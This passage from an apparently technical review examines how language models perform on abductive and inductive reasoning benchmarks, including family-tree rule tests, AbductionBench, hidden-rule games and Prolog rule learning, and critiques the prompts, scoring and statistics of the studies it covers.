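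The zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt puts the answer cue "The selected rule and facts are:" directly before "Let's think step by step", so the model has to follow the cue with an explanation and give the list later. Some correct explanations may have been marked wrong for this reason. ChatGPT's few-shot results may also reflect a formatting problem, since with familiar names it scored 1.0% on one tree and between 7.4% and 13.2% on the other nine.

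A looser score, such as the number of correct facts in each answer, would have helped separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of the format.

The abduction scores can be used to check how often the models found a proof in deduction. If a model guesses with 50% success whenever it has no valid derivation, the share of statements it settles with a valid derivation is twice its accuracy minus 100%. The table applies this formula to the few-shot deduction scores.

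| Model | Relation names | Estimated share settled by a proof in deduction (%) | Proof accuracy in abduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Arbitrary symbols | 10 | 10 or 18 |
| GPT-4 | Arbitrary symbols | 35 | 44 |
| ChatGPT | Familiar names | 34 | 10 or 22 |
| GPT-4 | Familiar names | 82 | 69 |

With symbols in place of familiar names, the models were about as good at abduction as at deduction after correcting for guessing. Tang and colleagues report that models do better at deduction, and suggest this may be because GPT models predict each word from the preceding ones, much as deduction moves from premises to conclusions. The corrected estimates give little support to this explanation, because most of deduction's lead with symbols comes from lucky guesses. With familiar names, deduction is still ahead, as one would expect if the models could judge many family statements without working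 out a complete proof. The estimates are rough, since the two tasks used different examples and half of the deduction statements were false.

### A shorter context

Without worked examples, GPT-4 did almost equally well with familiar names and with symbols. Tang and colleagues suspected that the long list of facts masked the advantage of familiar names, so they repeated the test on a smaller tree of about 12 people. The scores below, in percent, are for zero-shot chain of thought.

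| Model | Relation names | Small tree | Full-size tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Arbitrary symbols | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4 | Arbitrary symbols | 46.7 | 32.1 |
| ChatGPT | Familiar names | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 | Familiar names | 59.8 | 31.8 |

GPT-4's score with familiar names nearly doubled on the small tree. The percentages fit a test of 92 observations, so that increase is very unlikely to be chance. GPT-4's 13-point advantage for familiar names on the small tree is less certain. Tang and colleagues conclude that familiar names still help in a short context, but only GPT-4 did better with them. ChatGPT got about nine observations right with symbols and five with familiar names.

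They attribute the improvement to the shorter context, which leaves fewer irrelevant facts to search through. The proofs were probably shorter too, because a family of 12 has few distant relatives, so fewer of its observations need the long rules for second cousins or great-aunts. To separate the two causes, the experimenters could have kept the observations the same and removed unrelated branches of the tree.

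### When a fact is missing

Rule-based abduction is harder when part of the theory is missing. If the prompt in the ProofWriter example about the cow left out the fact that the cow is round, a model explaining why the cow likes the squirrel would have to propose that fact rather than select it from the prompt.

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) includes 27 datasets, three of which are of this general kind. NeuLR, built by Xu and colleagues, uses neutral content so that world knowledge does not help. The second is the abductive part of ProofWriter. The third, UniADILR-HGc, is a set of constrained problems in which the model generates a hypothesis. Each score below comes from 50 questions, with three attempts at each. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy with a direct-answer prompt, then with a step-by-step prompt.

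| Model | NeuLR | ProofWriter | UniADILR-HGc |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 58.7 → 64.7 | 37.3 → 40.0 | 42.7 → 33.3 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 68.7 → 66.0 | 40.0 → 44.0 | 72.0 → 76.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 54.0 → 70.7 | 42.0 → 47.3 | 64.0 → 46.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 30.0 → 64.0 | 39.3 → 17.3 | 40.0 → 2.7 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 28.0 → 62.0 | 15.3 → 52.7 | 9.3 → 4.0 |

Written steps helped most models on NeuLR, especially the two small ones. Results on the other datasets are much less consistent. On ProofWriter, the steps raised the score of Gemma-4-E2B by 37.4 points and lowered that of its larger sibling Gemma-4-E4B by 22.0. On UniADILR-HGc, four of the five models did worse with steps. (Salimi and colleagues also tested three Qwen models, but many of their step-by-step runs were incomplete, and the scores cover only the completed ones.)

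Salimi and colleagues conclude that chain of thought helps when a model must derive an explanation by chaining premises but often hurts when it must generate an open-ended hypothesis. They cite UniADILR-HGc as an example of open-ended generation, which is odd because they also describe it as constrained and score it by exact match, as they do ProofWriter. A language model judged the NeuLR answers and could accept different wording. The losses with chain of thought may therefore come partly from answers in the wrong form, a problem that the worked examples probably solved for GPT-4 on the family trees.

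Another version of the task applies to whole knowledge graphs. Salimi and colleagues describe a benchmark by Bai and colleagues (2024) in which the observation is a group of entities and the model generates a logical formula to explain the group. If the group is Lisa and two other women, for example, the formula might pick out every woman who has a sister with children. The score measures how closely the entities that fit the formula match the observed group. Several formulas can pick out the same group, so a perfect match does not show that the explanation is right.

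### Explanations and consequences

Models sometimes give a consequence of an observation when they should explain it. Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, using very short problems that each have a rule, an observation, and a choice between a hypothesis, its negation and "Neither is a good explanation". If everything sold at a shop is waterproof and certain shoes are waterproof, the best explanation is that the shoes are sold at the shop. If the rule is instead that everything waterproof is sold at the shop, it follows that the shoes are sold there, but this doesn't explain why they are waterproof, so the right answer is "Neither".

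The researchers wrote 216 such problems, and "Neither" is correct for half of them. They also turned each problem into a deduction. The table gives accuracy in percent with no examples and with eight examples.

| Model | Abduction, no examples | Abduction, eight examples | Deduction, no examples | Deduction, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31.0 | 29.6 | 33.8 | 46.3 |
| GPT-4 | 41.7 | 28.7 | 72.2 | 95.8 |
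| Llama 3 8B | 37.5 | 28.7 | 43.5 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.0 | 75.5 | 53.2 | 84.7 |

A model that always answered "Neither" would score 50% on abduction, and only Llama 3 70B with examples scored higher. Without examples, GPT-4 never chose "Neither" on the 108 problems where that was the right answer. On 103 of them, it chose the statement that follows from the rule and the observation, apparently solving a deduction problem instead. Abe and colleagues suggest that models may have seen fewer abduction problems than deduction problems in training.

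The eight examples show only the answers, and the experimenters limited replies to 10 tokens, so the models could not write out any reasoning. GPT-4's drop from 41.7% to 28.7% is therefore not evidence against chain of thought, but it does show that examples can fail to convey what a task requires. With examples, GPT-4 still chose "Neither" on only three of the 108 problems and made more mistakes on the rest. Llama 3 70B picked up the distinction, and its accuracy on the "Neither" problems rose from 0.9% to 63.0%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

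Without examples, GPT-4 was also right more often when the rule agreed with common sense (47.0% of problems) than when the rule contradicted it (34.8%).

### Preferring the simplest explanation

Several hypotheses can explain the same observations, and *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tests whether models prefer the simplest. Its problems resemble those in PrOntoQA, which Saparov also built. Each describes an invented hierarchy of creatures, such as wumpuses, but leaves out some statements. The model is also given a few observations and must propose hypotheses that explain them. Some hypotheses are abductive, such as inferring that Amy is a wumpus from her properties. Others are general rules, so the test mixes abduction with induction.

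An answer is weakly correct if it explains every observation and strongly correct if it matches the reference, which is the simplest explanation. A third measure, quality, compares how much work each hypothesis does:

quality = average uses per proposed hypothesis ÷ average uses per reference hypothesis

A "use" is one appearance of a hypothesis in a proof of an observation. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained gets 0. In one example, the reference has three hypotheses, including that all rodents are mammals, with three uses each. A longer answer states separately that all rats and all squirrels are mammals, and adds that all cats are hairy. It has five hypotheses and ten uses, an average of 2 compared with 3 for the reference, so its quality is 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.67.

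With one hidden statement and a hierarchy only one level deep, all the models exceeded 80% on both weak and strong accuracy. With several hidden statements, most models' accuracy fell from above 80% at one level to below 50% at two. At four levels, every model still explained all the observations at least 20% of the time, but rarely with the simplest answer. Typical mistakes were reversing a rule ("all mammals are cats"), repeating an observation as its own explanation, and inventing unnecessary hypotheses.

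Sun and Saparov also gave the models eight worked examples with written proofs. Examples with hierarchies as deep as the one in the question improved strong accuracy and quality at three and four levels. Examples that were all one level deep brought no significant improvement. On the family trees, by contrast, GPT-4 gained a lot even though the examples covered only short rules. This may be because a longer family rule adds more conditions of the same kind, whereas a deeper hierarchy requires choosing the level at which to place the explanation. Models also sometimes copied creatures from the examples into their answers.

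The reasoning models GPT-5.4 and o3 did consistently better than Llama 3 70B, but they too found some explanation more often than they found the simplest one. The examples always contained reasoning, so the study does not measure how much writing out the steps helps compared with answering directly.

### Judging everyday explanations

AbductionBench measures the gain from step-by-step prompting over direct prompting, mostly on problems without explicit rules, such as diagnoses, mysteries and everyday events. Averaged over its datasets, the step-by-step prompt improved four of eight models, by up to 10.2 points. It made almost no difference to one and lowered the other three by at most 1.5 points. The direct prompt only asks for a short answer, so some direct answers may contain reasoning.

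The type of task mattered more than the prompt. On ART, a set of two-sentence stories with a gap in the middle, accuracy averaged 84.5% when the model chose from supplied explanations and 38.2% when it had to write its own. Choosing between short explanations may need little written reasoning, since Jev, a commercial system that returns a choice without generating any text, got 86.7% on the ART choices. But Jev got only 36.0% on True Detective, a set of long mysteries, where the best language model got 73.3%.

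Salimi and colleagues also examined where chains of thought go wrong, using a language model to split each chain into steps and grade them. In three of the eight models, correct chains used 72% of the observations in the question and incorrect chains used 61%. Correct chains also compared the candidate explanations more thoroughly. Whether a chain moved from evidence to explanation or the other way round made almost no difference. Across all eight models, incorrect chains more often contained a claim that the model later contradicted and never corrected, and this difference was present from the first steps.

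In one mystery, Uncle Ezra steals a signed book. In an incorrect reply, GPT-5.6-Luna concluded in its second sentence that a note tucked into chapter 16 pointed to Rusty, who knew that the chapter was important. It then treated every later clue as evidence against Rusty. In a correct reply, the same model started from the fact that only Ezra controlled the book's hiding place. A single judge model graded the replies, and the researchers did not systematically test its reliability.

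Longer chains were less accurate. On short questions, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 78.5% of the time with two-step chains and 53.1% with eight-step chains. Models may write more about harder questions, so this does not show that the extra steps reduced accuracy.

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 160 ART questions to 120 people and seven reasoning models. The models wrote longer traces on the questions that took people longer, even after he corrected for question length. The correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. Difficulty also affected accuracy similarly, with people answering correctly 82.5% of the time on questions that DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong.

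Arthur did not compare answers with and without reasoning, but he reports that a higher effort setting improved accuracy on the hardest third of the questions. If that holds more widely, long chains are a sign of difficult questions and may help with them.

Written steps may matter less than whether a model changes its explanation as evidence arrives. In one part of AbductionBench, models had to name the group behind a cyberattack from evidence given over four to six turns. They answered directly at each turn, and the experimenters switched off built-in reasoning where they could. In 78.5% of 400 cases, the model named the same group every time. Only seven cases went from a wrong first answer to a correct final one, and two went from right to wrong. Qwen-3.5-2B changed its answer in 48% of its cases but never named the right group.

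## Induction: finding a rule from facts

In induction the prompt contains no rules, so the model has to write the rule itself, and more than one rule may fit the facts. To explain an observation in the family-tree test, the model instead picks one of the 28 rules in the prompt.

Suppose a prompt contains the facts (Lisa, sisterOf, Alice) and (Alice, motherOf, Bob) and the observation (Lisa, auntOf, Bob). At least three rules account for the observation:

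1. sisterOf(x, y) ∧ motherOf(y, z) → auntOf(x, z)
2. sisterOf(x, y) ∧ parentOf(y, z) → auntOf(x, z)
3. female(x) ∧ male(z) → auntOf(x, z)

Rule 3 also makes Alice the aunt of her own son, which is false. Rule 1 does not cover a father's sister, so it fails when the facts include one. Rule 2 passes both tests, but it would fail in a family that counts an uncle's wife as an aunt.

Gandarela de Souza, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Inductive Learning of Logical Theories with LLMs*, state the two tests formally. The learner has background facts B, positive examples that the rules should yield, and negative examples that they should not. It must find a set of rules H such that

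B ∪ H ⊨ e for every positive example e
B ∪ H ⊭ e for every negative example e

where ⊨ means "logically implies". They call the first condition completeness and the second consistency. A learner therefore has to propose candidate rules and test them. Written steps could help with both, because a model can write down a candidate and check it against one example after another.

### The aunt rule as a template

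The Symbolic Tree test limits the candidates with a template. For aunts, a template with a blank for every condition looks like this:

#(x, y) ∧ #(y, z) ∧ #(z, w) ∧ ++(x) → auntOf(x, w)

Here # stands for parentOf or its inverse, childOf, and ++ stands for male or female.

One way to fill the blanks is to take one of the aunt pairs listed in the prompt, such as Lisa and Bob, and look for a path of three parent or child facts between them. Lisa is a child of Carol, Carol is a parent of Alice, and Alice is a parent of Bob. Lisa is female, so the filled rule is

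childOf(x, y) ∧ parentOf(y, z) ∧ parentOf(z, w) ∧ female(x) → auntOf(x, w)

A second aunt pair can then confirm the rule. Most of the work is searching for the path, and generalizing from one path to a rule is a small step.

The reference rule is complete but not consistent, because it too makes Alice the aunt of her own son. If Carol, Lisa, Alice and Bob are the only people in the family, the rule's body holds for two pairs and only one pair is an aunt and nephew, so its confidence is 0.5. The prompt requires only a rule that entails the listed aunt facts, so the answer still counts as correct, but a model that also checked for false consequences could justifiably reject it.

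### Scores on the family trees

The table gives the percentage of rules that match the reference exactly, averaged over ten trees. The last column converts these percentages into numbers of correct rules out of 280 (28 per tree).

| Model | Relation names | Direct | Zero-shot chain of thought | Correct rules, direct → step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Arbitrary symbols | 6.10 | 7.86 | 16 → 22 |
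| GPT-4 | Arbitrary symbols | 9.28 | 8.93 | 26 → 25 |
| ChatGPT | Familiar names | 36.4 | 32.2 | 102 → 90 |
| GPT-4 | Familiar names | 52.5 | 53.9 | 147 → 151 |

One rule is worth 3.57 points on a single tree and 0.36 points on the average. GPT-4's scores under the two prompts therefore differ by one rule with symbols and by four with familiar names. (Three of ChatGPT's direct scores with symbols, such as 9.09%, are impossible with 28 rules but fit 22, so those runs apparently left out some rules.)

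The largest difference is that ChatGPT got 12 fewer rules right with step-by-step prompting when the names were familiar. Its step-by-step score was lower on seven trees, higher on two and the same on one. This could be a real effect, but the ten trees are weaker evidence than they seem because they all use the same 28 rules. With familiar names, GPT-4 got 14 to 16 rules right on every tree under both prompts. If every rule had the same chance of success, the count would typically vary by two or three, so GPT-4 probably got mostly the same rules right each time.

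With symbols, neither model did better than guessing. Tang and colleagues list a random baseline of 3.57%, which is one rule in 28, but filling in the blanks at random would do better than that. A template with one parent blank and one gender blank has four fillings, so a random filling is right a quarter of the time. A template with six parent blanks has 128 fillings. If every template has a blank for each condition of its rule, random filling gets an average of

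4/4 + 6/8 + 8/16 + 4/32 + 4/64 + 2/128 ≈ 2.5 rules per tree

or about 8.8%. All four scores with symbols are within the range that chance would produce around this figure.

Familiar names help partly because the name reveals part of the answer. Anyone who knows that aunts are female needs to guess only the parent blanks, which doubles the expected score to about 17.5%. GPT-4 could also write some of the rules from memory. On the first tree, under the step-by-step prompt, it got 15 rules right with familiar names and the full list of facts, and still got 10 right when the experimenters removed the facts and left only the template and the names. It got six right with symbols and five with shuffled names. ChatGPT got seven right with familiar names and the facts, and two in each of the other conditions.

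The lack of a few-shot result for induction is a large gap, because worked examples helped GPT-4 with abduction far more than the step-by-step phrase did.

### With only the relevant facts

Tang and colleagues also tested ChatGPT on a single tree with arbitrary symbols after removing every fact irrelevant to the rule in question. Its score rose from 7.14% (2 rules) to 67.9% (19 rules). The rule-mining program AMIE+ found 18 rules on the first tree, which appears to be the same tree. The step-by-step phrase made no difference with or without the irrelevant facts.

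ChatGPT could therefore turn a few facts into a rule, even when the relations had meaningless labels, but it struggled to find those facts in a long list. In deduction, preselecting the relevant facts raised its step-by-step score by only about three points, so finding the right facts matters much more in induction.

The step-by-step phrase did not help here, although written steps should help with such a search. The prompt may be partly responsible because, as in abduction, the answer cue comes directly before the phrase, which could lead the model to give the rule first and search afterwards.

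The 67.9% probably overstates what a better search alone would achieve. The experimenters had to know the rule to choose the relevant facts, so they did part of the induction themselves. If the remaining facts are that Carol is a parent of Lisa and Alice, that Alice is a parent of Bob, and that Lisa is female, the model only has to copy the directions of the links into the template.

### Games with hidden rules

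Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested induction without a template in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, which they presented at NeurIPS as *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025). They wrote variants of chess, Texas Hold'em, a dice game and blackjack, each with some ordinary rules and some invented ones. A model read a record of play and had to state the rules in words.

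In the chess variant, eight kinds of piece each follow one rule, and each piece moves at least three times. An ordinary rule might let a piece move any number of squares diagonally, while a special rule might let it move any number of squares in a straight line and then one square diagonally. GPT-4o compared each stated rule with the true one three times, and the majority verdict was used.

Most models identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules. On the special rules, the four reasoning models usually did worse than the other four. For one special chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were right less than 25% of the time.

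The comparison has weaknesses as a test of written reasoning. Jin and colleagues compared different models, not one model with and without reasoning. They used 32-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen reasoning model, which are far smaller than DeepSeek-V3. Size is unlikely to fully explain the reasoning models' worse results, since o3 also did worse than GPT-4o. GPT-4o was also the judge, and may have favoured rules worded like its own. Stronger models have since replaced all eight.

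A few moves can also fit more than one rule. In one printed example, a piece goes from c3 to f4. This fits the hidden rule, which is two squares across to e3 and then one diagonally. It also fits the model's rule, a straight line followed by one square vertically, because the piece could have gone across to f3 and then up. Other moves by the same piece could distinguish the two rules, but only if the model checks them.

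### How errors enter a chain

Jin and colleagues explain the results with a mathematical model in which a chain of thought is a series of corrections to a belief. Let m_k be the belief after step k and y* the right answer. Each step poses a smaller question, obtains evidence g_k, and moves the belief part of the way:

g_k = α_k (y* − m_{k−1}) + ε_k
m_k = m_{k−1} + γ_k g_k

Here α_k, between −1 and 1, measures how well the question is aimed, ε_k is random error in answering it, and γ_k, between 0 and 1, sets how far the belief moves. Subtracting y* gives the remaining error e_k = m_k − y*:

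e_k = (1 − γ_k α_k) e_{k−1} − γ_k ε_k

With γ = 0.5 and α = 0.8, each step removes 40% of the previous error and adds some noise. With α = −0.2, the question points the wrong way and each step increases the previous error by 10%.

This gives three ways to fail. A model can ask the wrong questions (a breakdown error), answer them wrongly (a solving error), or stop too early or too late (a summary error). Jin and colleagues also claim to prove that the expected error always falls up to some ideal chain length and rises after it. That does not follow from their own formula for constant α and γ. With ρ = 1 − γα, initial squared error b₀ and noise variance σ², the expected squared error after N steps is

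E(N) = b₀ρ^(2N) + σ²γ²(1 − ρ^(2N)) / (1 − ρ²)

When α is positive, this moves from b₀ towards σ²γ²/(1 − ρ²) without changing direction. The model explains why badly aimed steps do harm and why an early mistake persists if later steps do not correct it.

Two people then read each failed chain from three of the reasoning models and sorted the errors by type. The table shows the range of each type's share across the twelve combinations of model and game, with an example from chess.

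| Error | Example | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | Looking for prime numbers in the names of squares | 3.4–14.0 |
| Solving: invented rule | A flexible "angular trajectory" | 11.3–26.4 |
| Solving: overgeneralisation | "3 or 4 squares in any direction" | 10.2–28.6 |
| Solving: misplaced arithmetic | Any square within a distance of about 8 | 40.0–61.0 |
| Summary | Writing "vertical" after reasoning about a diagonal shift | 1.0–7.6 |

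Misplaced arithmetic was the most common error in every combination. This category is less clear-cut outside chess because some of the hidden rules involve arithmetic. In the dice game, for example, a roll with a prime total beats everything else.

The prime-number example shows how little testing some chains contain. After analyzing a move from b2 to e4, the model generated the rule that a piece may move to squares whose file and rank add up to a prime. But e is the fifth file, and 5 + 4 = 9 is not prime, so checking the rule against that move would have been enough to reject it.

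### What structured prompts repaired

Jin and colleagues wrote a prompt for each kind of error. For breakdown errors, they told the model to list the pieces or cards and their attributes, propose rules, and check them against the case at hand. For solving errors, they gave it a sample of careful reasoning that avoids arithmetic. For summary errors, they limited the output to 1,000 tokens and told the model to stop once it had the answer.

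All three prompts raised accuracy on the special rules. Listing and checking helped most in chess and blackjack, and the sample reasoning helped most in dice and Texas Hold'em. Combining all three usually worked best, though a single prompt sometimes did better. The combination brought gains of 20% to 40% on several special rules in chess and dice, and in most games it put the reasoning models ahead of the non-reasoning ones.

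Some of the gain may come from hints in the listing-and-checking prompt, which gives "a prime number sequence" and "triplets" as examples of what to look for. One of the Hold'em rules concerns five consecutive primes. A fairer test would use examples that resemble none of the hidden rules. Even so, the results suggest that the reasoning models' low scores were at least partly due to how they reasoned, since the same models did better when they reasoned in a more orderly way.

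### Testing rules against known answers

A chain of thought can also supply candidate rules, which a more reliable method then tests. *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (Zhu, Xue and colleagues, 2023) presents a version of this idea called Hypotheses-to-Theories and applies it to CLUTRR, where a model must know, for example, that a sister's mother is one's own mother.

In the induction stage, the model answers training questions step by step and states a rule each time it combines two relations. A program collects the rules and keeps two counts for each, the number of questions in which it appeared and the number of those that the model answered correctly. Then

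confidence = correct answers with the rule ÷ all answers with the rule

If a rule appeared in 40 answers and 30 of them were right, its confidence is 0.75. The program keeps rules whose frequency and confidence exceed set minimums. A correct rule's confidence can drop because another rule in the same answer was wrong, so the method needs many questions. On CLUTRR, it needed about 500 questions to produce a clear gain.

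In the deduction stage, the prompt contains the library of surviving rules and worked examples that show the model how to look them up. The table gives accuracy in percent on 200 symbolic CLUTRR questions, which list the family relations directly. Training questions needed two or three relations, and test questions needed two to ten.

| Model | Few-shot chain of thought | With its own rule library | With GPT-4's rule library |
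|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 21.2 | 37.6 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4 | 50.6 | 64.3 | – |

Zhu and colleagues also classified errors by hand and found that wrong rules made up 65% of chain-of-thought errors on CLUTRR. The learned rules improved accuracy mostly by reducing these errors. When they replaced the rules' conclusions with random ones, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 9.9%, so the library's content mattered, not just its format. On the version of CLUTRR written as stories, the same library raised GPT-4's accuracy from 48.7% to 59.1% but left GPT-3.5's almost unchanged, because most of GPT-3.5's errors there had other causes.

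GPT-4 had surely seen most family rules in training, so on CLUTRR the method mostly filters rules the model had already partly learned. A harder test used 250 puzzles in which the model must find the function that turns one list of numbers into another. The method raised the share of puzzles GPT-4 solved completely from 46.0% to 56.2%. With GPT-4's rules, GPT-3.5 solved 34.4%, compared with 15.2% under ordinary chain of thought, so it could apply many rules it could not find.

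This success is compatible with the failures in the hidden-rule games, where a model had to propose a rule and judge it within one chain, from a handful of moves. Zhu and colleagues used chains only to propose rules, and compared the results with known answers to as many as 2,000 questions. Their method does not apply where no such answers exist.

### Stating a rule and using it

Finding a rule, stating it and using it are loosely connected abilities. Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024) tested this in *An Incomplete Loop* with linear functions such as f(x) = 20x − 13. The model saw five input-output pairs, for example (−10, −213), (9, 167) and (4, 67), and had to compute the value for a new x. GPT-4-turbo was right 30% of the time from the pairs alone and 96% when the prompt stated the function.

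Models did much better when asked to state the function before using it than when given only the example pairs. Liu and colleagues call stating the function first "abduction" and answering directly from examples "induction", but stating a rule from examples is induction in the sense of the family-tree test. The model proposed five functions, and a scoring method picked the one that best fitted the pairs. GPT-4-turbo's proposed slopes had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ones, compared with 0.56 for GPT-3.5 and close to zero for two Llama 2 models.

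The researchers then checked whether GPT-3.5 answered correctly in the cases where it stated the correct function. The correlation was 0.0013, so the model's ability to state the rule was practically unrelated to its ability to answer correctly without one.

Stating rules also helped less as the rules became harder to find. In a small invented language, GPT-4-turbo worked out 87% of the time that "lug" meant blue, while GPT-3.5 identified a word meaning "repeat twice" only 15% of the time. Stating rules still helped with this language but mostly did not help with Kalamang, a real language with fewer than 200 speakers, where the GPT models got four or five of 18 grammatical features right.

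### Writing rules as a program

Gandarela and colleagues generated 105 small datasets that used arbitrary names such as p2 and c65. Each contained gaps and irrelevant facts. A model read the facts and the positive and negative examples, then wrote rules in Prolog. An interpreter ran the rules and reported the scores and the misclassified examples, which the model used to revise its rules. The model had up to four rounds, and the best result counted.

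GPT-4o was competitive with Popper, a leading conventional program for this task, especially when the data contained more errors. This is much better than GPT-4's near-chance scores with symbols in the family trees, but the scoring is more forgiving because a partly correct set of rules earns a partial F1 score.

The logically simplest problems were not the easiest for the language models. Popper was most reliable on plain chains, where rules link relations in a line, as in a family path, and no language model beat it there at every noise level. Gandarela and colleagues conclude that keeping track of long chains of relations is harder for the models than handling complicated rules, which agrees with ChatGPT's difficulty in finding relevant facts in a tree.

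Noise lowered scores more where several rules contributed to one conclusion. On one such category, GPT-4o's F1 score fell from 0.75 to 0.22 as the noise level rose from 0.1 to 0.3. With feedback from the interpreter, scores sometimes fell from one round to the next, and more than three rounds brought no significant improvement overall. All of GPT-4o's faulty programs were valid Prolog, so its remaining errors were in the logic, such as rules that mention relations absent from the data.
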